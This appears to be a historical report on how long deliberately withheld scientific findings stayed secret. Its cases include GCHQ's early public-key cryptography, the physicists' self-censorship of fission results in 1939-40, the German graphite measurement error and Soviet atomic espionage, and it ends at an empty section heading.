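# How long deliberately withheld scientific findings stayed secret, from nuclear fission to cryptography

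## What counts as withholding a finding, and how is its lifetime measured?

Scientists normally publish what they find, and much of their standing depends on publishing first. Occasionally they have withheld a result because they thought it dangerous, or a government has made them withhold it because of its military value. American physicists withheld measurements of uranium fission in 1940. Governments have withheld bomb designs and the mathematics of ciphers, biologists have delayed papers on influenza, and since 2019 some companies have restricted AI models. Estimates of how long such secrecy lasts range from about one year to more than forty, and much of that variation arises because people measure different things.

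Public-key cryptography is a convenient example. It lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, and secure banking and online commerce depend on it. James Ellis, a cryptographer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proved that it was possible in an internal report of January 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a workable method in November 1973, according to Ellis's own account, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published essentially Cocks's method in April 1977. Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997, according to the US National Security Agency's profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

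The British secret therefore lasted about six years if it was that public-key cryptography is possible, three years and four months if it was Cocks's method, and about 24 years if it was that GCHQ had got there first. The two shorter figures measure GCHQ's head start over public researchers. The longest mostly reflects the habits of professional cryptographers, who, according to Ellis, normally reveal their secrets only when continued secrecy clearly no longer brings any benefit.

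### Ways of holding back

A withheld finding is a result that its holders could have published but chose not to, or that someone with authority over them ordered them to keep back. Withholding is called *self-censorship* when researchers or editors agree to it among themselves, without legal compulsion. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how, from the summer of 1940, a committee of American physicists read papers on fission before journals printed them and stopped the sensitive ones, without government involvement. Such an arrangement relies on persuasion, and a physicist who refused to join risked little beyond the anger of colleagues.

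*Classification* is withholding that a state imposes, with penalties for disclosure. In the United States, nuclear weapons data are "born classified", meaning that they are secret from the moment somebody produces them, without an official decision, and have no expiry date. The government can also impose secrecy through patent law. Under rules in the Federal Register (2025), the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order whenever the head of an interested government agency judges that disclosing an invention would harm national security. While the order lasts, the patent office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent.

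*Redacted publication* announces a result but withholds the details needed to repeat it. The model case dates from December 2011, when an expert board advising the US government recommended that two unpublished papers on making the H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible in mammals include their general conclusions but omit their methods (NIH, *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*, 2011). The recommendation was not binding. Google researchers later used a more elaborate version in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026). They announced how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the encryption behind most cryptocurrencies, but instead of the attack itself they offered a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else.

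In the same statement, the NIH mentioned a plan to give the missing influenza details to people with "a legitimate need". This is *restricted access*, in which a finding circulates only among vetted people. When an AI company gives a model only to selected users because of what the model can do, this is usually called *restricted release*. Software security has a variant with a deadline, called *coordinated disclosure*. The person who finds a flaw keeps it private for a limited time so that the maker can repair it, and then publishes it.

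A *moratorium* differs from withholding a finding because it pauses the research itself. In July 1974 a group convened by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until an international conference could assess the hazards. The conference met seven months later. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and describes it as universally observed.

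During the months of the moratorium, there was no result to steal or leak. The danger was that somebody would do the experiment. The sponsors of a moratorium have to trust everyone capable of the work, most of whom they have never met, while people who keep a secret have to trust only those who already know it. The sponsors must also say publicly which experiments they mean, which gives useful information to anyone inclined to ignore them. A moratorium lasts until its sponsors lift it or somebody breaks it. Until then there is no finding to publish or hide, so a moratorium has no lifetime in the sense that a secret does.

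### What there is to hold back

The atomic bomb depended on several discoveries, so it makes little sense to ask how long it stayed secret without saying which discovery is meant. Of the discoveries Weart lists as necessary, several were in print by March 1939: that neutrons split uranium, that the splitting releases more neutrons, and which isotope splits. Others, made between June 1939 and the spring of 1940, stayed unpublished.

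Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) separates an *idea hazard*, where a general idea is enough to create a risk, from a *data hazard*, where the risk lies in specifics such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a weapon blueprint. To judge how long secrets last, it helps to divide what is withheld more finely into the fact that something is possible, a key measurement, a working method, and a physical or digital object.

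The fact that something is possible is the smallest of these, but it can be the most useful to an imitator. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in the early 1950s, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, that a scientist who knows a problem to have an answer "is already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". The percentage isn't literal, but knowing that an answer exists does help. Most people avoid open problems because their work may be wasted if there is no solution. Ellis recalled that in the 1960s everyone, Ellis included, thought it obvious that secure communication needed a shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative. Then Ellis came across a wartime telephone company report describing a scheme that worked without one. Once Ellis had asked whether ordinary encipherment could do the same, the proof took a few minutes. The quantum computing researcher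 Craig Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework.

The fact that something is possible is also the hardest thing to hide once anyone acts on it, because acting on it reveals it. Wiener thought that the one secret of the atomic bomb the United States might have kept was that a bomb could be built. Using the bomb in August 1945 revealed this to every physicist in the world. The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel advising the Pentagon, whose task force on secrecy included the physicist Edward Teller, overstated the point when it claimed that nobody had ever managed to keep the truly important discoveries secret. Its examples were the bomb and hypersonic flight, which are hard to use without revealing that they are possible. GCHQ kept the possibility of public-key cryptography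 secret for six years, during which it did nothing with the idea that outsiders noticed. Even so, silence has to be inconspicuous to work, since, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Redacted publication discloses the possibility from the outset and tries to protect the layers beneath it.

How long a key measurement stays secret depends largely on whether rivals measure it correctly themselves, since anyone with the right instruments can get the same number. In 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor, and they withheld the figure. German physicists made their own measurement later that year and got it wrong. Because they believed their result, they gave up on carbon and the secret held.

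The Defense Science Board thought secrecy was most worthwhile for working methods. Its task force recommended concentrating classification on detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, which it considered closer to "the technical arts" than to science, and leaving nearly all basic research open. It thought the volume of classified technical information could shrink by as much as 90 percent. The reasoning is plausible because a production method consists of many small choices, and a rival who learns one of them still has to work out the rest.

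A thief can use a stolen object without being able to make it or understanding how it works, whether it is a virus sample, a quantity of enriched uranium or the *model weights* of an AI system (the learned numbers that make up the trained model). A copy of a digital object is as good as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there. Nobody will independently rediscover a particular set of weights, but a competitor can train a different model that does the same things, so for objects "rediscovery" has to mean building an equivalent.

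### Three measures of a secret's lifetime

How long a finding stayed secret also depends on whom it stayed secret from. Three intervals cover most of what people mean:

- *Time to rival*: how long until a competitor or adversary had the finding, by any route, whether research, spying, a leak or reading it in a journal.
- *Time to rediscovery*: how long until someone outside found the same thing independently.
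- *Time to public*: how long until the finding was openly available, whoever published it.

By these definitions, Cocks's method became public after three years and four months, when it appeared in the MIT memo. GCHQ's admission in 1997 is recorded separately, as the date of acknowledgement. Histories that treat 1997 as the end of the secret overstate how long the mathematics stayed hidden.

Time to rival can never be longer than time to public, because rivals can read whatever is published. It can be much shorter, and the public may not learn for decades that a rival had the finding. Time to rediscovery is hard to observe. Once a finding is public, nobody can discover it independently, so if its owners release it after ten years, we know only that rediscovery would have taken longer than that. Someone who rediscovers a finding may also keep quiet, leaving the date unrecorded.

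In a contest between a few capable parties, such as an arms race, time to rival is the measure that matters. In the Franck Report of June 1945, a committee of scientists on the American bomb project based its argument on this interval. The committee expected Soviet physicists to retrace the American steps within a few years, however hard the United States tried to conceal them, and concluded that secrecy could protect the country for no longer than that. Arvin Quist, in the handbook *Security Classification of Information*, calls the interval "lead time" and corrects it by subtracting the time the information would have taken to reach the adversary without classification. If a secret holds for five years, and rivals would have taken one year to notice and absorb an open publication, secrecy has delayed them by four years.

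Time to rediscovery matters when deciding whether to withhold a finding at all. Vetting, locks and prosecutions can prevent leaks and theft, but they can't stop another laboratory from making the same discovery, so this interval is roughly the longest that even perfect security could keep a finding secret. It depends on how many capable people are looking. Secrecy can also force an organisation's own teams to rediscover a result. Wiener recalled that three wartime military projects needed an integral equation he had helped to solve. Because the projects worked at different levels of secrecy and could not consult one another, each had to find the result for itself, which lost six months to a year and probably more.

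Time to public matters most when almost anybody could pose the danger, as with a software flaw or a method for altering a pathogen, because an attacker without spies or a large laboratory has to wait until the details are public. Until then, everyone else who could have used or checked the work has to wait too. Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium in December 1940 and sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war, as the physicist Jeremy Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

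Some disagreements about how long secrets last look smaller once the measures are separated. The Defense Science Board guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital. Quist observes that some nuclear weapons data have stayed classified for over forty years. The board was guessing how long it takes a rival to learn the information, while Quist's figure is how long the information has been legally classified, which can continue long after every rival knows it. Other disagreements are real. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War, rejected the claim that no secret keeps for long, and cited years of successful secrecy about a method of detecting submarines.

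It is fairer to count a secret's lifetime from the day its holders first had the finding, if anyone recorded it, than from the day they wrote it up. Ellis reports that a third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, wrote up a method for agreeing on a key in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published the same method, but had thought of it much earlier. Counting from the write-up would leave out that earlier period.

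### What falls outside

Much scientific secrecy has nothing to do with danger. Weart distinguishes the withholding of fission results from scientists' much older custom of keeping a result to themselves until it is ready, so that nobody else can use the hint to get ahead. Ordinary trade secrets are also a separate subject, since a leak mainly harms the firm. So are commercial cover-ups, in which a company hides evidence that its product injures people, because the secrecy harms people whom disclosure would protect. Military plans are excluded too, because they lose most of their value once the operation is over, however well they are protected.

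This leaves the deliberate withholding of results that their holders thought dangerous or militarily valuable. Some cases are harder to classify because a company calls a product too dangerous to release but also profits from being the only one to have it. This report counts such cases if danger was a stated reason, and notes the profit motive. Findings that are still secret also meet the definition, but they are missing from the report. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that 5,792 patent secrecy orders were in force in the United States at the end of September 2018. Outsiders can't tell how long those inventions will stay hidden or how many of them a rival already has.

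## Why did physicists fail to keep fission quiet in 1939 and succeed in 1940?

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarding uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, produced much lighter elements. Meitner and Frisch, two physicists in exile, explained in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939) that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two and releasing a great deal of energy, a process they named fission. None of them tried to hide the discovery. Hahn published almost at once, although he was worried about the Nazi regime, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Over the next eighteen months, a few physicists tried to hide the evidence that fission could keep itself going.

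A single fission releases far too little energy to be useful. But a neutron triggers each fission, so if fission also releases neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Whether the reaction grows depends on how many more fissions each one causes, on average. If 1,000 nuclei split and the average is 1.1, the next round has 1,100 fissions, and after a hundred rounds there are nearly 14 million per round. If the average is 0.9, the next round has 900, and the reaction dies out well before the hundredth. If the average is two, then starting from a single fission, about 80 rounds would split every atom in a kilogram of pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily.

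A fission has to release well over one neutron for one to cause another fission, because some escape and the surrounding material absorbs others. A chain reaction can continue with half of the neutrons lost if each fission releases two, and with about 70 percent lost if each releases three and a half. In early 1939, physicists therefore most needed to know the average number released per fission. It was hard to measure because an experimenter had to distinguish a few new neutrons from the many that had been used to start the fissions. The accepted value today is about 2.5.

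### Szilard's secret patent

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in London in September 1933, more than five years before anyone knew about fission. He had fled Germany that spring, and an H. G. Wells novel about atomic war had made a great impression on him. From March 1934 he applied for patents describing how such a reaction would behave, including the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that could sustain it. An inventor in Britain could keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so Szilard gave the chain reaction patent to the Admiralty, which sealed it in 1936, according to his *Reminiscences* (1968).

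Szilard's patent lacked an element that worked. He first suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong, and British physicists were unimpressed. He had given up by 21 December 1938, when he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard about fission, and on 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram cancelling his letter.

Historians disagree about what Szilard wanted from the patent. He said he wanted to keep the idea from becoming public. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argued in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard mainly hoped to attract official attention, since military and technical experts would have to examine a secret patent. The experts did not fund him. Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was looking for lessons about advanced AI. According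 to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

The patent stayed secret until 28 September 1949, but the idea in it did not. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction independently in 1934, as Ord notes. When news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of such a reaction within about a week. Discovering fission had been the difficult step, so once it was known, sealing the patent protected very little.

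### Three weeks in spring 1939

Szilard had wanted physicists to agree on secrecy since 1935, when he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart reports that he expected most people to think this "premature" until it was too late. In January 1939, in New York, he tried again with Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University as a refugee from Fascist Italy. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent, which he called remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it".

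This is how Szilard remembered it some twenty years later. In his own later account, quoted in *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (Esposito, 2008), Fermi left out the quarrel and simply listed himself among the physicists who "agreed privately to delay further publications". It took him more than a year to agree for good.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris, whose team was the most likely to be doing the same experiments. The letter was a weak appeal for secrecy, because it said that Szilard might propose it by cable in a few weeks and was writing now so that Joliot would understand the cable. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he did not mention secrecy. The French team waited for the cable, and when none came they assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

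On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from fission at Columbia, and Fermi's group soon found them by a different method. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into the rest of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued with Fermi in Washington about whether to publish. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

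By then Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had announced in *Nature*, on 18 March, that fission releases neutrons. When Fermi heard, he said there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published how many neutrons it releases, and that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to withhold his too, because they could read his results but he could not read theirs. Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who was slow to decide.

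Szilard's friends used the delay to recruit supporters. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that they could do no harm. Meanwhile manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two leading British physicists, promptly promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan could work but drafted instructions to his institute in Copenhagen anyway. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to stop publishing, and Szilard's friends brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, which left the French as the main group yet to agree.

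Joliot's team replied around 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news agency, Science Service, had already told the press about the Carnegie group's work. This was a misunderstanding, since the Carnegie physicists had found *delayed* neutrons, which fission fragments give off some seconds afterwards and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. A second Science Service release, on 16 March, wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result. If the French saw it, as Weart thinks very likely, they would have concluded that the Americans had both leaked the secret and taken the credit. Szilard cabled a correction, but Joliot answered that he favoured publishing now. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which the journal printed on 22 April.

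The French had other reasons, which they later described to interviewers. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. The team thought that a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away, while nuclear power looked much closer, and they needed to publish first to raise money for it. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. Weart suggests they might have taken the proposal more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. They also did not believe that papers passing between laboratories in four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union.

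Most of these reasons would have remained even if the Science Service error had been corrected. A team that kept quiet risked losing priority and funding to any team that didn't, and it had no way of checking on the others. Pegram had also decided to publish, and Szilard believed that Pegram, too, was misinformed. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that Maurice Goldhaber there knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they were already known all over the country. In fact, Szilard himself had told Goldhaber about the results, after Goldhaber promised to keep them secret.

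The attempt lasted just under three weeks, from the meeting in Washington to Joliot's refusal. It began a day after the first fact it was meant to protect, that fission releases neutrons, appeared in print.

The paper of 22 April prompted action in Britain and Germany. After reading it, George Thomson warned the British government and began planning uranium experiments. In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. According to Ord, a secret German meeting on fission followed on 29 April. The French estimate of neutrons released per fission was about one too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The Columbia physicists had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction seem barely possible.

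Even so, silence in Paris would probably have caused only a delay. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the possibility of a fission bomb was common knowledge in 1939, although most physicists thought that building one would be a job for the next generation. Any well-equipped laboratory could eventually have counted the neutrons. But Weart notes that only the Paris and Columbia groups were then trying to, so a pact might have held up the official programmes for the last few months before the war.

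### How it worked in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, kept publishing. Szilard pressed for secrecy with the new uranium committee that President Roosevelt had set up after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein. He proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names. On 27 April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's rare meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves, but the government would take no action.

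Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. The paper also served as a threat when Einstein wrote to an intermediary with access to Roosevelt that it would appear unless somebody stopped it. His letter helped bring about the April meeting. The government declassified the paper after the war.

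Next, that spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones, so a reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The measurement suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would be a good one. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. This time Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi gave in. The public learned in August 1945 that the American reactors used graphite, and their paper on the measurement is in the second volume of Fermi's collected papers, published in 1965.

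In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and turn by steps into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and persuaded Turner to ask for a delay. The *Physical Review* printed Turner's paper in 1946.

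However, on 15 June the same journal published a related letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the first step in the process Turner predicted. According to Weart, they had not seen the connection with fission. Private persuasion was always likely to miss such cases, because physicists who don't know that a result is sensitive have no reason to hold it back, and explaining why it is sensitive spreads the secret further.

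Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and the protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already organising a more systematic way to withhold papers. Breit had just joined the National Academy of Sciences and persuaded a committee of its research council to consider censorship. As chairman of the subcommittee on uranium, he wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group circulated the papers by mail and decided which to hold. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research.

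Much of what had defeated Szilard in 1939 no longer applied in 1940. Physicists in the warring countries had already stopped publishing on fission, so an American who held back a paper was less likely to lose the credit to physicists in Paris. Breit needed the cooperation of only American editors, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal. His request came from a committee of the National Academy, whereas Szilard's had come from a few refugees. France was also falling, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the United States was now "essentially on a war basis".

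Ord reports that German physicists had the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, about two months after Turner, and that the British had it by early 1941. Fritz Houtermans reached it again in Germany in August 1941, working entirely from published papers, mainly a Soviet one from 1940, according to *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024). No competent physicist read his report until 1944. The Germans could not make any plutonium because they had no strong enough source of neutrons. German knowledge of the idea therefore did the Americans little harm, since the hard part was turning it into a bomb.

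### Did hiding the carbon figure mislead Germany?

The strongest argument that the 1940 secrecy mattered concerns carbon. Weart argues that publishing Fermi and Anderson's figure might have changed the course of the war, because the German physicists had given up on carbon after their own measurement and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, blamed a measurement by Walther Bothe for the decision to give up on carbon.

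In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth recalculated the results in the German reports. Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons as an area, here in millibarns, and a good moderator has a low value. Heisenberg had estimated 3 for carbon. Karl-Heinz Höcker, another member of the project, calculated that a carbon reactor would not work if the value reached 7.8. In January 1941 Bothe and Peter Jensen measured a sphere of the purest graphite that Siemens made in quantity and got 9.2. To find out how much of this came from impurities, they burned some graphite and measured the ash, which accounted for only 1.7. They attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself.

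Bothe and Jensen had missed boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million matter. Much of the boron escaped when the graphite burned, so it was not in the ash, and chemists did not understand why until the 1950s. Bothe and Jensen had also used a value for how carbon scatters neutrons that was about a fifth too low, as had Fermi. Using modern values, Park and colleagues put pure carbon at about 3.2 and the Siemens graphite at 7.7. Bothe's result was therefore wrong for pure carbon but fairly close for the graphite Germany had.

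The American figure was unreliable too. Fermi and Anderson got 3.0 for carbon in April 1940, close to the right answer, but they were using ordinary commercial graphite and made errors that cancelled out. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe, Fermi measured graphite ash and found less than half the absorption he expected. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping in the burning and kept pressing the manufacturers, who told him that boron-free graphite was not worth the research. An unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania rescued the project. In May 1942 a test pile of graphite made from it passed on 0.995 neutrons per fission, and in December Fermi's first reactor in Chicago passed on more than one.

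Germany had no such coke. Its imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of every kind. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found the boron in the Siemens graphite within months of Bothe's experiment. Bothe apparently never heard of the finding directly, probably in part because the army distributed project reports only to people it thought needed them. By February 1942 the army knew about the impurities and judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Park and colleagues call giving up graphite a rational decision.

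They make a good case that Germany could not have built a graphite reactor in 1942, but it is less clear that Fermi's figure would have been useless to the Germans in 1941. A published value of 3.0, compared with Bothe's 7.5, would have clearly suggested impurities, and Joos had already found that carbon made from sugar contained almost no boron. Hanle suggested using such carbon as a pure reference sample if anyone was still considering carbon. Withholding the figure probably denied Germany a good reason to keep working on graphite, though that work was unlikely to succeed at the time. It also kept the figure from the British, who had measured graphite wrongly themselves and turned to heavy water until the Americans told them about the mistake.

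Ord adds that Soviet physicists correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published it in 1940 in the *Physical Review*, the journal in which Fermi's result did not appear. The countries that needed the result seem not to have noticed it. The Soviet physicists did not pursue graphite either, because they assumed that the uranium and graphite had to be evenly mixed, which doesn't work with natural uranium. Publishing a result therefore does not guarantee that a rival will use it, although German physicists would have been more likely to notice a number from Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize in 1938.

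According to MIRI's summary, Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project somewhat in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This seems about right for the carbon figure. Wellerstein puts more weight on the system of secrecy that the campaign left behind. In an interview with Grace, he traces a gradual change from the physicists' self-censorship to civilian government secrecy and then, by 1943, to military secrecy. The people who built the early stages expected the secrecy to be temporary.

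### What the missing papers revealed

Breit's system had one unintended effect. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, two young physicists in Leningrad, discovered that uranium occasionally splits without being hit by a neutron. The result was important, but no American responded to it. Igor Golovin, who worked with their supervisor Igor Kurchatov, later said that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb, according to a passage from a history by Herbert York quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books.

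In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, searched recent foreign physics journals for work on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library. He concluded that all three countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union needed its own programme. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, when the names of well-known physicists began to disappear from the journals, but a two-year gap in publication would have been much harder to explain away than a gap of a few months.

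Stalin's government had other evidence besides Flerov's letter. According to Scientific Russia's profile of Flerov, the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the West was working on nuclear weapons. Ord is unsure whether the Americans could realistically have avoided revealing their project. Fermi and other well-known physicists would have had to keep publishing convincing papers about uranium for years without helping anyone. But the absence of papers could show Flerov only that a project existed, and Soviet physicists learned about plutonium from spies in 1943.

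## How long did the designs of the atomic and hydrogen bombs stay secret?

When Flerov noticed the missing papers in 1942, Soviet intelligence already had a summary of Britain's secret bomb research. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had passed it on in September 1941. The summary covered the MAUD report of July 1941, in which a committee of British physicists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. The British had also sent the report to the United States, but the head of the American uranium committee filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Ord thinks the Soviets may therefore have learned of the British results slightly before American physicists did.

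The plutonium route took longer to leak. Turner had described it in May 1940, and Soviet intelligence first reported it in March 1943, possibly thanks to Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British project. *Implosion*, the use of conventional explosives to compress a bomb's nuclear core, leaked within months. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico, reorganised in mid-1944 to focus on it. Ord writes that Theodore Hall, a young physicist there, described implosion to the Soviets in October 1944, but dates their first knowledge of it to March 1945. Hall's report may have taken that long to reach the physicists in Moscow. By October 1945 they also had a very detailed account from Fuchs, who had moved to Los Alamos the year before.

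Soviet leaders were slow to act on all this. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected the documents were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises a history by David Holloway. In 1943 the Soviet project had only about 20 scientists. Its head, Igor Kurchatov, could not tell them about the spying, so he used seminars to suggest promising lines of research and let them do the work themselves. Stalin did not offer Kurchatov whatever he wanted until after Hiroshima.

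### How much time did spying save?

The usual estimate is that espionage sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by one to two years. Ord traces the upper figure to the historian Richard Rhodes, who based it mainly on the argument that, without spies, the Soviets would have learned about plutonium in August 1945, when the Americans published it, instead of in March 1943. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence by 1951 or 1952, two or three years after its first test in August 1949.

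Rhodes assumes that no Soviet physicist would have thought of plutonium in the meantime, although physicists in Germany and Britain had done so within a year of Turner. Some evidence supports this assumption, since the Soviets overlooked McMillan and Abelson's published letter on neptunium for three years, until spies drew their attention to plutonium.

But getting an idea earlier speeds up a project only if a lack of ideas is holding it back. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, concludes that the shortage of uranium and the state of heavy industry slowed the Soviets most. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Kurchatov said that uranium captured in Germany let him start his first plutonium reactor about a year early. If he was right, that uranium saved the Soviets about as much time as all their spying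 did, by the lower estimate.

The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design used at Nagasaki, but Soviet engineers could not simply copy it. Their glues, washers and solder differed from American ones, so they had to measure the properties of their own materials even where they had full American details, as Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) note in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, citing Gordin.

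The American monopoly lasted just over four years from the first test in July 1945. Groves had told the Senate to expect 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war tended to say about five. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets generally gave longer, less accurate estimates. Groves knew how little uranium the Soviets had, but he did not foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would redirect a ruined economy toward building a bomb, and he seems to have ignored the spies.

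Some of the spies' identities stayed secret far longer than the information they stole. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reports that until 1995 the public knew of only two spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs and a machinist named David Greenglass. A third became known that year, and the article identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer.

### What the Smyth Report released

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a technical history of the bomb by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. President Truman personally approved its release. In *The Smyth Report*, Wellerstein (2017) knows of no other case in which a concise history of a secret weapon appeared within days of its first use.

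Smyth wrote in the report's preface that people needed some basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. Groves wanted to limit what people could say, because about 500,000 people had worked on the project and many were about to leave. In the foreword, he told them they could discuss anything in the report but should keep everything else secret. He thought releasing some information and drawing a clear line would protect the rest better than trying to withhold all of it.

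The rules let Smyth include facts that readers already knew or could easily guess, and facts with "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". His report outlined how the Americans had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium, but it left out the chemistry and engineering needed to do the same, and it didn't mention implosion at all. Bernstein thinks it mainly revealed how hard it was to produce the materials. Some officials, particularly the British, had worried that the report would help the Soviets too much. Ord thinks it would have helped most other countries more, since the Soviets already knew much of it and used it mainly to check what their spies had told them.

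The one exception was a sentence about reactor *poisoning*, in which by-products of fission build up and suppress the chain reaction. It appeared in the first printing, an army edition of about 1,000 copies, and disclosed that poisoning had nearly prevented the big plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from running. Someone then decided to withhold it, and Princeton University Press left it out of its edition that September. The Russian translation mostly follows the Princeton edition, but in 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that it includes the missing sentence word for word. Soviet readers had evidently compared the two editions line by line. According to Ord, the deletion alerted them to how important the problem was, so leaving the sentence in would have been safer.

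### The Pennsylvania seminar

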